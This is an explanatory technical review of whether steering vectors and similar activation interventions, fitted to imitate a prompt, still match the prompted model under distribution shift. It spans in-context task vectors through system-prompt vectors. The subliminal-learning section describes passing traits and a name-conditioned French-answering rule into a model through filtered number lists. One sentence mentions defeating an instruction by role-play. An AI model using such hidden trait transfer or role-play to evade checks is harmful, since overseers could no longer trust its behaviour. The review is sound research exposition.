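# Whether activation-space interventions fitted to imitate a prompt still match it on new inputs and tasks

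## How an intervention is fitted to imitate a prompt, and how the copy is tested

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights (the parameters set in training). A prompt alters the same numbers. When a company puts the instruction "Do not give investment advice" before every conversation with its chatbot, the model computes different numbers for each word of the customer's question and of its own reply. Researchers can record that difference, build a small rule that produces roughly the same one, and then remove the prompt. The company no longer has to process the instruction on every request, and it can adjust how strongly the instruction applies. But a rule built from one batch of questions may stop matching the prompt on the next batch, and the usual scores can fail to show the mismatch.

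### What a prompt does to the activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and these vectors are the model's activations. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) intervened on the residual stream, a vector for each token that starts as a numerical code for that token. Every layer adds its result to this vector, and the model turns the final version into probabilities for the next token. In GPT-2-XL, one of the models they steered, the vector has 1,600 entries.

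Attention is the operation that brings information from earlier tokens into a later token's vector. It is also the only route by which a steering prompt reaches the reply, as Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, point out. Anyone with access to the activations can therefore isolate the prompt's effect. Run one fixed reply through the model twice, once with the instruction in front and once without, and subtract:

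$$\Delta_t = h_t^{\text{prompt}} - h_t^{\text{no prompt}}$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ in some chosen layer. Adding the exact $\Delta_t$ back would restore the prompted activations in that layer, although later layers still couldn't attend to the instruction's tokens. However, $\Delta_t$ varies with the question and the reply so far, and computing it requires the prompt that the operator wants to drop. An intervention approximates $\Delta_t$ with a rule that takes less computation. The simplest intervention is a steering vector, which is the same every time and is multiplied by a number called the steering strength.

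The prompted teacher is the model run with the prompt in its context, and the steered student is the same model run with the intervention instead of the prompt. The terms "teacher" and "student" come from knowledge distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of another.

### Three ways to fit the student

**Averaging differences.** The developer collects many questions, runs each with and without the prompt, and averages the gap. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* does this with questions to which a user has or has not attached a wrong suggestion, taking the activations at the last token of the prompt. For $N$ questions and a given layer, the vector in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) amounts to

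$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation for question $i$ with the suggestion attached and $b_i$ the activation without it. This is a difference in means. Turner and colleagues had used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". The sycophancy experiment then tries positive and negative strengths and keeps whichever most favours the correct answer over the user's wrong one, so the vector may end up cancelling the added text's effect instead of copying it. The averaging step contains no check against the teacher's output, and any claim that the result imitates a prompt has to come from a later test.

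**Minimising activation error.** The developer adjusts the intervention to bring the student's activations as close as possible to the teacher's, usually measured by squared distance. Among fixed vectors, the mean difference already minimises squared error over the tokens that were averaged, in the layer where it was computed. The remaining error is the variation of $\Delta_t$ around its mean, which only a more flexible rule can remove. Heyman and Vandeputte fit such a rule, Prompt Steering Replacement, which sets the strength separately for each token, and they count the error in the steered layer and every later layer.

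Similar activations do not guarantee similar behaviour. In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) distil large models into smaller ones. They note that two activation errors of the same size can shift the output probabilities by very different amounts, depending on which tokens the error favours. When they translated intermediate activations into token probabilities before comparing them, their smallest student model averaged 21.1 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers, against 20.4 with plain squared error. The concern is sound in principle, but addressing it this way raised the score by less than a point in that experiment.

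**Matching next-token probabilities.** This approach ignores the activations and compares what the two runs predict. Let $c$ be the prompt, $x$ the question and $y_{<t}$ the reply up to token $t$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student at that token is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The loss for a reply is the average of $D_t$ over its tokens, the form that *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives for distillation in general. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose that after the word "I" the teacher gives "cannot" a probability of 0.9 and "suggest" 0.1, while the student splits them evenly. Then $D_t = 0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2$, or about 0.37.

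Developers also use other training objectives. Swapping the roles of $p_T$ and $p_S$ gives the reverse KL divergence, which is 0.51 in the same example and penalises the student most for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. *DIAL* (2026), a single adapter that takes the text of an instruction as input, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Developers can also train the student to assign higher probability to the teacher's replies. If those replies are unfiltered samples, this is equivalent, on average, to minimising the KL divergence above, summed over the reply.

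Context distillation can use the same kind of loss, but it trains the prompt's effect into the model's weights, as in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026). An intervention leaves the weights unchanged, and the operator can switch it off.

### How far a test lies from the fitting data

A distribution shift is a change between fitting and use in the kind of input, the task, the length of the conversation or the way the model samples its text. Suppose a developer fits an intervention to imitate the investment instruction on a few hundred customer questions, some about shares and some about cooking. The mildest test uses new questions from the same collection. A harder test uses topics the collection lacked, such as pensions or cryptocurrency, and a still harder one uses new tasks, such as summarising an analyst's report or writing code that picks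 stocks. In a long conversation, the investment question may arrive at the twentieth turn, after pages of unrelated talk. An adversarial user creates a more severe shift by wording the request to defeat the instruction, perhaps by asking the model to play a stockbroker. Changes to the sampling settings are also distribution shifts, though they don't fit well into this order. Raising the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, doesn't change the question but still leads the student to produce replies it seldom produced before.

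"Held-out" usually means the mildest of these. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 406*, a lesson from an AI company on training a prompt into the weights, shows how little such a test can require. The prompt gives rules for identifying a sentence's language. The student trains on twelve sentences in twelve languages, then correctly labels ten of twelve new sentences in the same languages. Its two mistakes, Turkish labelled as English and Urdu as Arabic, repeat the teacher's mistakes on the training sentences. These repeated errors are fair evidence of copying. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed it, because the tutorial scores the student against the true labels and never runs the teacher on the new sentences.

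Tests on distant inputs often don't measure whether the student still matches the prompted teacher. Ye and colleagues train a student on mathematics, then run it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and call the result out-of-distribution performance. They report scores for the original model and the trained students, but not for the prompted teacher. The comparison therefore shows whether training damaged an unrelated skill, but not whether the student does what the prompt would have made it do on those inputs.

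Interventions may work less well on inputs further from those used to fit them. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested steering vectors under altered user and system messages and found that they generally did worse than on familiar inputs, and that some changes reduced performance more than others.

### Ways of departing from the teacher, and averages that hide them

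A copy can differ from its teacher because the behaviour weakens, as when the student reveals a share tip that the teacher would have withheld, or because the text itself gets worse. When Turner and colleagues steered the model OPT away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8, which the toxicity score alone would not have shown.

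The remaining difference is spillover, where the behaviour appears on inputs for which the prompted model would not show it. If the prompted model is given the instruction and then asked about bread, it answers about bread. A steering vector still acts on the bread question. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activations it is applied to. Its effect on the bread question is therefore hard to predict from its effect on investment questions, and a test made up only of investment questions cannot detect spillover.

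Weakening and spillover can cancel out in an average. For example, a test might have equal numbers of investment and cooking questions and measure how often the model refuses. The teacher refuses every investment question and no cooking questions. The student refuses only half the investment questions, which is weakening, and also half the cooking questions, which is spillover. Both refuse 50% of questions overall, so a report that gives only the average shows a perfect match, even though the student is off by 50 percentage points on each topic. This is silent divergence, a departure from the teacher that the reported score or average does not show.

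Averages in real experiments do hide this much variation. On several datasets in the 2024 study of steering vectors, steering produced the opposite of the intended behaviour on almost half the inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average but often pushed individual samples the wrong way. Neither study compares a student with a prompted teacher input by input, so they show that the averages can't be relied on, but not how often a copied prompt fails in this way.

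A student can also score well without matching its teacher. One of the students that Ye and colleagues trained on a medical prompt answered 76.3% of 500 test questions correctly, while its teacher, the same model with the prompt in context, answered 66.4% correctly. The student must therefore have departed from its teacher on at least about 50 questions. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how well distilled language models performed and how closely they agreed with their teachers. Tests therefore need to measure separately whether the behaviour appears and whether it matches the teacher's.

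### When a gap shows a failure to generalise

Suppose a student's average KL divergence from its teacher is 0.31 on new topics. If it was 0.05 on the questions used for fitting, the student has failed to generalise. If it was already 0.30, the student is underfitted, because it never matched the teacher even on the fitting questions, and the new topics added almost nothing to the divergence. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a paper reports only the figure for new topics. More varied questions may help a student that fails to generalise, while an underfitted one needs a more capable intervention or better optimisation.

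Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations on image classifiers in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* Given enough examples, a small network agreed with a teacher of identical design on more than 99% of test images. A larger network on a harder dataset agreed with its teacher far less often, although it also had the teacher's design and could in principle have matched it exactly. It disagreed on test images partly because optimisation had failed to make it match the teacher on the training images. With steering, an exact match may not even be possible, because a fixed vector of 1,600 numbers has to reproduce what a prompt does inside a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Underfitting is therefore the first thing to rule out.

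The raw gap between teacher and student also has to be scaled, because a prompt affects some inputs more than others. An instruction about investments barely changes an answer about bread, so the teacher's and student's outputs will be close there even if the intervention does nothing. The same instruction may greatly change an answer about pensions. If the student reproduces the same share of the prompt's effect on both questions, the absolute gap will be larger on the pension question. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore divide the student's activation error by the size of the prompt's effect. A value of 0 means a perfect copy, and a value of 1 means that the student's activations are no closer to the teacher's than the plain model's are.

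### Fixed text and free text

Everything so far assumes that teacher and student are at the same point in the same reply. A teacher-forced comparison ensures this by feeding both the same text, often a reply the teacher generated, and comparing their activations or probabilities token by token. If the student would have produced a different fifth token, the comparison at the sixth still uses the one in the text. In free generation, the student's own fifth token becomes part of the input for all later tokens.

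*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) states the general result that a system trained by imitation, with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the expert's own path, can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps on its own path. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the intuition: the chance that the first error falls at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and a learner that never recovers gets every step from there on wrong. With an error rate of 1% and a reply of 100 tokens, teacher forcing finds one wrong token on average, but a student that never recovers from its first error would produce about 37. Language models often do recover, so this is the bad end of the range, but no teacher-forced score shows where in the range a given student falls.

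The teacher's text also helps the student in a way that error rates don't capture. If the teacher's reply opens by declining to recommend shares, the student is likely to keep declining whether or not the intervention works, because the refusal is already in the context. A student given only the question has to produce that opening itself.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect for methods that rewrite single facts in a model. With an instruction before each question in both conditions, switching from teacher forcing to free generation cut the success rates of two editing methods, ROME from 93.0% to 85.1% and WISE from 83.8% to 59.2%. Without the instruction, a third method stayed at 100%. These answers are a few words long, and longer texts leave more room for drift. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026), which studies models that handle images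 and text, reports that the gap between the two kinds of accumulated error widens with length.

When the teacher and student generate freely, their replies use different words, so the tester can't compare them token by token. The tester can instead score each reply for the behaviour, but the average scores can match even when the two behave differently. A compromise is to let the student write and then compute the teacher's probabilities on the student's text, which is also how *DIAL* and Ye and colleagues fit their students. This covers the situations the student gets itself into, but the teacher has to continue text it would not have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the teacher's predictions drift further from those it makes on its own replies as the student's text gets longer. The students in that paper were much smaller than their teachers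 and wrote long chains of reasoning, so the drift may be milder when teacher and student are the same model.

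## Vectors taken from worked examples in the prompt

A prompt can set a task without stating it. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model will usually continue with "Yellow", because the two worked examples show the rule. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2023, two groups independently found that a single vector can reproduce much of the examples' effect. The idea of copying a prompt into activations goes back to their work. In these experiments, the prompted teacher is the model given the examples before the question, and the steered student gets the vector in place of the examples.

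### Overwriting the last arrow

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took their vector from the final arrow, the token after which the model has to give its answer. They expected the middle layers to have gathered the rule there. But the arrow's activation also depends on the question, so a vector taken after "Corn" would be partly about corn. They dealt with this by using a dummy question:

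1. Write out the examples, add an unrelated word such as "Plum" and an arrow, and run the model.
2. Save the final arrow's activation at some layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on the real question alone, "Corn →", and overwrite the arrow's activation at layer $L$ with the task vector.
4. Let the remaining layers finish. They can still read "Corn" through attention, but the examples are no longer there.

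They chose $L$ by measuring accuracy on separate development questions. The vector replaces an activation rather than being added to it, so there is no steering strength to set.

The tests ran seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on new questions from 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as naming a country's capital or giving a verb's past tense. With the vector in place of the examples, the models kept about 80–90% of the full prompt's accuracy on average. With neither, they answered only 10–20% of questions correctly.

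Results on individual tasks varied much more than that. LLaMA 13B named capitals correctly 84% of the time with the vector and 86% with the prompt, but translated French to English correctly only 54% of the time with the vector and 72% with the prompt. Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model, scored 26% with the vector and 76% with the prompt on English to Spanish. The questions were of the same kind as the examples, so these gaps look more like underfitting than a failure to generalise.

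Hendel and colleagues also left the examples for one task in the prompt while injecting the vector for another. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. An injected vector can evidently override a prompt that is still in the context.

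### Choosing attention heads by their effect

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started with a similar method. They averaged the last token's activation over many example prompts and added the average to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. They then looked for a better vector in the attention heads, the units in each attention layer that separately take information from earlier tokens and add their results to the residual stream.

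To find the heads that matter, they broke the examples on purpose. Shuffling the answers leaves a prompt with the usual layout but no rule to infer. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, overwrote the output of one head $a$ with its average $\bar a^{\,t}$ from intact prompts for task $t$, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

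Averaging this over prompts and tasks gave each head a score. GPT-J has 448 heads, and the ten with the highest scores form the set $\mathcal{A}$. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

Todd and colleagues used the same ten heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. They added $v_t$ to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the model's layers.

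On six tasks with no examples in the prompt, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, while the plain average reached 9.5%. The function vector raised the accuracy of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters from 8.2% to 83.8%. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J scored 46.1% and Llama 2 scored 74.2% with the vector. These tests included only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten examples in the prompt, so the ten-example prompt's score is 100%. With shuffled examples in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy with the vector rose to 90.8%, probably because the examples still showed the layout and the kind of word to produce.

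Losses were larger on tasks with two steps. When GPT-J had to take the last word of a list and put it in the past tense, it was right 89% of the time with examples and 18% with the vector. Llama 2 70B lost much less, scoring 98% with examples and 93% with the vector. But when the second step was translation into French, its accuracy fell from 84% with examples to 13% with the vector.

### New wordings, running text and other formats

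The standard extraction prompt labelled questions "Q:" and answers "A:". With 20 other layouts and no examples, GPT-J averaged 40.0% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for the original. Todd and colleagues call the two results similar, which seems generous, although accuracy varied a lot between layouts.

A larger test had more favourable results. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, wrote eight wordings for each of 12 tasks and tested vectors from each wording on the other seven, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the difference between mean activations on prompts with examples and prompts without. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, antonym accuracy was 73.8% under the wording used for extraction and 74.4% under the others. English-to-Spanish accuracy fell the most, from 83.3% to 65.6%. These figures are for the best layer and steering strength, so they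 somewhat overstate the method's performance. Across the models, a vector's accuracy under its own wording correlated strongly with its accuracy under the others (0.80 to 0.93). Nadaf concludes that most failures under a new wording occur because the vector was already weak under its original wording, rather than because it failed to transfer.

Larger changes in prompt format do change the vector's effect. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same seven relations from English questions, French questions and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal across formats. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonym examples with English–French translations and ended with "salty". The antonym vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The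 one from French prompts raised the probability of the first tokens of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Here the format changed the correct next token, whereas all of Nadaf's wordings for a task called for the same answer.

Opiełka and colleagues also built a vector from different heads, chosen because they represent a relation similarly in every format. This vector raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format it came from, but it did not work when the prompt contained no examples of the task, which is the case that matters for replacing a prompt.

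Ordinary sentences differ even more from the extraction prompts. Todd and colleagues inserted a word into sentences such as "When I think of x, I usually" and added a task's vector at every token GPT-J generated. With the antonym vector, the antonym appeared within five tokens 61.1% of the time after this opening, and it never appeared without the vector. The past-tense vector succeeded 16.1% of the time after the same opening but 67.2% of the time after "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", although the change in wording has no bearing on the task.

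### Why one vector may act like one example

A vector for antonyms can't work by moving a word's representation to that of its opposite. If adding $v$ turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", $v$ would have to be zero. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers a computation in later layers. To explain that computation, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that the injected vector works like one worked example, made by blending the examples in the original prompt.

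They derive the consequences in a simplified transformer. Questions and answers are vectors $x$ and $y$, the rule connecting them is a matrix $W$ with $y = Wx$, and the model has to infer $W$ from the examples. Earlier theory had found that one attention layer in such a model estimates the rule, up to a scaling factor, as

$$W' = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

and answers a new question $x$ with $W'x$. Each example contributes a multiple of its own answer $y_i$, and the multiple is larger when $x$ resembles $x_i$. With several examples, different questions can get answers pointing in different directions.

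The blended example holds only a weighted sum of the questions, $\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, and the same weighted sum of the answers, $\bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. The estimate shrinks to a single term:

$$W' = \bar y\,\bar x^\top, \qquad W'x = (\bar x \cdot x)\,\bar y$$

Every answer is now some multiple of $\bar y$. A matrix with this property has rank one.

The limit matters for tasks that run in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". Such a task needs $W'x = y$ and $W'y = x$. Since $x$ and $y$ are both multiples of $\bar y$, one is a multiple of the other, say $y = cx$. Then $x = W'y = cW'x = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and the rule can only return its input unchanged or reverse its sign.

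Opposites satisfy this condition if their vectors differ only in sign. Let "happy" be $(1,0)$ and "sad" be $(-1,0)$, and blend the example "happy → sad" with weight 2 and "sad → happy" with weight 1. Then $\bar x = (1,0)$ and $\bar y = (-1,0)$, which give the correct answer for both words. For "happy", $\bar x \cdot x = 1$ and the answer is $(-1,0)$, or "sad". For "sad", $\bar x \cdot x = -1$ and the answer is $(1,0)$, or "happy".

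With the same weights, blending the examples also fails for the task of switching case. Let "a" be $(1,0)$ and "A" be $(0,1)$. The blend gives $\bar x = (2,1)$ and $\bar y = (1,2)$. For "a" the answer is $(2,4)$, which is correctly closer to "A". For "A" the answer is $(1,2)$, which is also closer to "A" when it should be closer to "a". Keeping the two examples separate would give the matrix that swaps the coordinates, and both answers would be right.

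Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. They compared the full prompt with the task vector on each direction of a task separately and then on both mixed together. Accuracies for a selection of the tasks, in per cent, were:

| Task | Forward: prompt / vector | Reverse: prompt / vector | Mixed: prompt / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
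| English to French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Singular to plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |

Copying a letter and giving an antonym are already two-way tasks, and the vector scored 98% and 73% on them, against 100% and 83% for the prompt. On letter case, the vector usually produced the right letter but did not determine which case to use, as in the worked example. The letter-case row is the clearest evidence because the prompt made no mistakes there, whereas on the mixed French task the prompt was right only 54% of the time.

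The vector capitalises letters with 91% accuracy, although the algebra, taken literally, implies it should fail at this task too. A rank-one matrix sends every question along the same line, so it could map "a" to "A" and "b" to "B" only if those answers happened to lie on that line. Real models have knowledge from training that the simplified model lacks. The looser claim that the vector resembles a single example fits the results better than the matrix does.

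Even the looser claim needs a qualification, because in Llama-13B the task vector with no examples in the prompt scored 85% on the linguistic tasks, while one real example gave 56%. The blend must therefore carry more information than a typical single example. When Dong and colleagues injected a separate vector at every arrow in prompts with one to four examples, accuracy on two-way tasks rose by only one to two points compared with injecting one only at the last arrow.

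Another possible reason for the student's losses is that the model spreads the rule across several layers, so a vector taken at one layer would miss part of it. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Yang, Lin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on problems such as linear regression. Task vectors appeared but were often weak, and in deeper models the information seemed to spread across layers. In one three-layer model, the vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, far below the 1.2 of random prediction but above the error with the full prompt.

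### Finding what a "not" applies to

Most of these tasks turn one word into another. Hendel and colleagues noted that they had tested only simple tasks with single-token answers and that harder tasks might need more than one vector. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) uses whole sentences. Yanaka and Yamamoto took sentences containing "not", "no" or "n't" from a collection of reviews and made sure the 1,078 test sentences used different combinations of words from those in the examples.

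One task was to extract the negating word, and the other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". Depending on the format, the model had to copy out the negated phrase, put brackets around the scope, or give only the scope's last word. Both models, GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, failed at a fourth format, labelling every token with 0 or 1, even with ten examples, so the researchers left it out of the vector tests. They built task vectors and function vectors from ten-example prompts in each model and scored them only on sentences the prompted model got right.

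The vectors recovered about 90% of those correct answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B when the task was to extract the negating word. They recovered between 0% and 50% when the task was to identify scope, depending on the model, format and method. Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on scope, perhaps because a task vector overwrites an activation and so removes earlier computations, while a function vector is added to the activation and leaves them in place.

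The test sentences were equally new in both tasks, so unfamiliar wording can't by itself explain why scope was harder. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may have trouble recognising a task that requires several tokens, or may not learn scope from the examples. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J's vectors had little effect even when the answer was only the last word. The study also didn't test the vectors on the sentences used to build them, so the scope vectors may never have encoded the task, which would make this another case of underfitting.

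The success on negating words is also weaker evidence than it looks, because always answering "not" would score 64.7% on the full test set, slightly more than either model scored with ten examples. A vector that just made "not" more likely could have recovered many of the correct answers without any analysis of the sentence. So the study gives little support for transfer beyond word-level tasks, though it doesn't rule it out.

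### Equal accuracy, different answers

All these accuracies compare an answer with the correct one, so they don't measure how often the student agrees with its teacher. On the task of naming the previous letter, LLaMA 7B scored 53% with the prompt and 52% with the task vector. If the teacher also got right every question the student did, the two might differ on as few as 1% of questions. If their correct answers overlap as little as possible, they differ on 95%. The student can also outscore its teacher, as it did with Ye and colleagues' medical prompt. On the task of naming the next letter, GPT-J scored 86% with examples and 100% with the vector, so the two disagreed on at least 14% of questions.

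Todd and colleagues, like Yanaka and Yamamoto, keep only the questions the teacher answers correctly, which brings accuracy closer to a measure of agreement. But this excludes the teacher's mistakes, which a faithful copy should repeat, and still compares only the answers. Opiełka and colleagues used KL divergence to compare whole next-token distributions, but only between students steered with different vectors, not between a student and the prompted model.

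The text after the answer can matter too. Given "The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J with the English–French vector answered "lien", the French word for "link", and then continued in French. Todd and colleagues read this as a sign that the vector had captured more than the one-word task in its examples. They count such a reply as a success because the right word appears within the first few tokens. They compared the steered model with GPT-J given no examples, so it is unknown whether putting ten translation examples before the same sentence would also have made the model continue in French.

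## One averaged vector in place of a system prompt

The vectors from 2023 replaced worked examples, and most of the tests used the same kind of question as the examples. A system prompt, the text an operator places before a whole conversation, has to work on whatever the user asks. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) computed a vector for such a prompt from requests for lists of numbers, then tested it on questions about favourite animals. Their experiments show how far an averaged vector can transfer, though their goal wasn't to replace prompts.

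### From number lists to favourite animals

Subliminal learning is an odd side effect of training one model on another's output. In the standard experiment, researchers use a system prompt to tell a model that it loves cats, then have it generate lists of numbers. They discard any list that seems to refer to cats and fine-tune (further train) the original model on the rest. The fine-tuned model then names cats as its favourite animal much more often. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Blank and colleagues found that the share of answers naming cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%, averaged over six training runs.

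They propose that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that training on the numbers teaches the model a similar vector. For the prompt's side of this they computed a difference in means:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(s_{\text{trait}} \oplus x_i) - h(s_{\text{neutral}} \oplus x_i)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a request for numbers, never a question about animals. The system prompt $s_{\text{trait}}$ begins "You love cats", and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ is a neutral one. The symbol $\oplus$ joins two texts, and $h$ is the residual-stream activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

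The trait is then measured on 50 free-form questions, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." This is a large distribution shift. A similar test for the instruction against investment advice would compute the vector from requests for number lists and then check whether the model avoids recommending stocks.

Vectors computed this way for different traits overlap because they all come from number requests. Blank and colleagues therefore subtracted the component shared across traits. They did the same for the average shift that fine-tuning produced in each model. After the subtraction, the vector and the fine-tuning shift for the same trait still pointed in similar directions, while those for different traits were mostly unrelated. The cat vector therefore evidently contains something specific to cats, even though it was computed from number requests.

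### Adding the vector and taking it away

To test whether the vector was sufficient, Blank and colleagues removed the system prompt and steered the model with the vector while it generated lists of numbers. For Qwen, they used three times the average shift at layer 23. They filtered the lists, fine-tuned the original model on them and asked it the 50 questions. In repeat runs with other training settings, the fine-tuned models named cats about 20 times as often as the original.

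To test whether the vector was necessary, they kept the system prompt and removed the vector's direction from the activations:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to length one. Models trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost no preference for cats.

Both tests score a model trained on the numbers, so they show whether steering leaves a similar trace in the numbers, not whether the steered model answers as the prompted one would. The removal test also can't show that the vector reproduces everything the prompt does. If the preference depended on five separate changes to the activations, removing any one of them might eliminate it. Setting a component to zero also erases whatever the unprompted model had along that direction. In a parallel test on the fine-tuned model, Blank and colleagues restored the original model's component instead of deleting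 it. That removed more than half of the preference, compared with nearly all of it in the other test.

### Sixteen animals and two ways of talking

In a more direct experiment, Blank and colleagues steered the plain model while it answered the preference questions. For each of 16 animals, they recorded the highest rate at which steering made the model name that animal. They compared these rates with the rates for models fine-tuned on numbers from the corresponding prompted teachers. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.752. Steering also predicted which preferences would transfer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

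The Qwen vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and the steered model named the animal in 0.0% of its answers. Fine-tuning on numbers also failed to produce a preference for these four animals. Peacocks were an exception to the general pattern, since their vector steered well but fine-tuning produced the preference only after ten passes through the training data instead of the usual two.

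A system prompt declaring a love of raccoons would presumably make the model name raccoons, but the raccoon vector does not. The cat and otter prompts differ only in the animal named, and if the raccoon prompt follows the same template, the rest of the wording can't explain why only some vectors work. Blank and colleagues suggest that the model represents some traits only weakly. They may be right, but their main evidence is the failure to steer, which is what they are trying to explain.

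The animal vectors may also have failed because they were all computed from number requests. The raccoon prompt may change little that is specific to raccoons while the model is listing numbers, but a great deal when the question is about animals. If so, a vector computed from animal questions would work, and the problem would be generalisation. If that vector failed as well, underfitting would be more likely, meaning that no fixed vector of this kind could reproduce the prompt. The experiment didn't test a vector computed from animal questions, so it can't separate the two explanations.

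An experiment on styles of speech gives some evidence for underfitting. Blank and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each style. One prompt in each pair asked for the style, for instance by adding "respond in pirate speak". The averaged vectors for pirate talk, Shakespearean language, happiness, nature and concise answers all produced their trait, but those for Gen-Z slang and baby talk did so less than 20% of the time, even at the best layer and strength the researchers found. These two vectors came from prompts that elicited the style itself, so a jump from numbers to ordinary language can't explain why they were weak.

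The traits that one vector did carry can affect almost any answer in the same way, whereas an instruction against investment advice should change only some answers. One vector might still be able to carry a conditional instruction like this. In an experiment in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a steering vector to create a teacher for the rule of answering in French if the prompt contained a female name. A model fine-tuned on that teacher's number lists answered in French on up to 17.0% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. A constant addition can therefore have an effect that depends on the input, because later layers combine it with everything else they compute. Blank and colleagues' traits don't test whether an average of a prompt's effects can capture such a condition.

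### Naming cats is not the same as matching the prompt

The comparison closest to measuring fidelity again uses number lists. Blank and colleagues took lists that Qwen had generated under the cat prompt and measured how well three versions of the model predicted them, using the average negative log-probability per token (lower is better). The plain model scored 0.727. Adding half the vector in every layer at the assistant marker lowered this to 0.682, and putting the cat prompt back lowered it to about 0.586, so the vector closed about 32% of the gap between the plain and prompted models.

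This comparison is teacher-forced. Because the prompted teacher generated the text, each model's excess over the teacher's own score roughly estimates its KL divergence from the teacher. That excess was about 0.141 per token for the plain model and 0.096 for the steered one. About two-thirds of the divergence therefore remained on the kind of input used to make the vector, so the vector underfit. A different strength might have reduced the divergence further. Blank and colleagues chose the layer, strength and token positions separately for different experiments, so they didn't test one fixed setting on both numbers and animals.

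*Subliminal Steering* (2026) gives a weaker hint that a prompt does more than add one vector. It describes a way to recover the vector behind a teacher's bias, but preliminary attempts failed when the bias came from a prompt. The method assumes that the teacher adds a single direction uniformly across neighbouring layers, and this may not hold for prompts.

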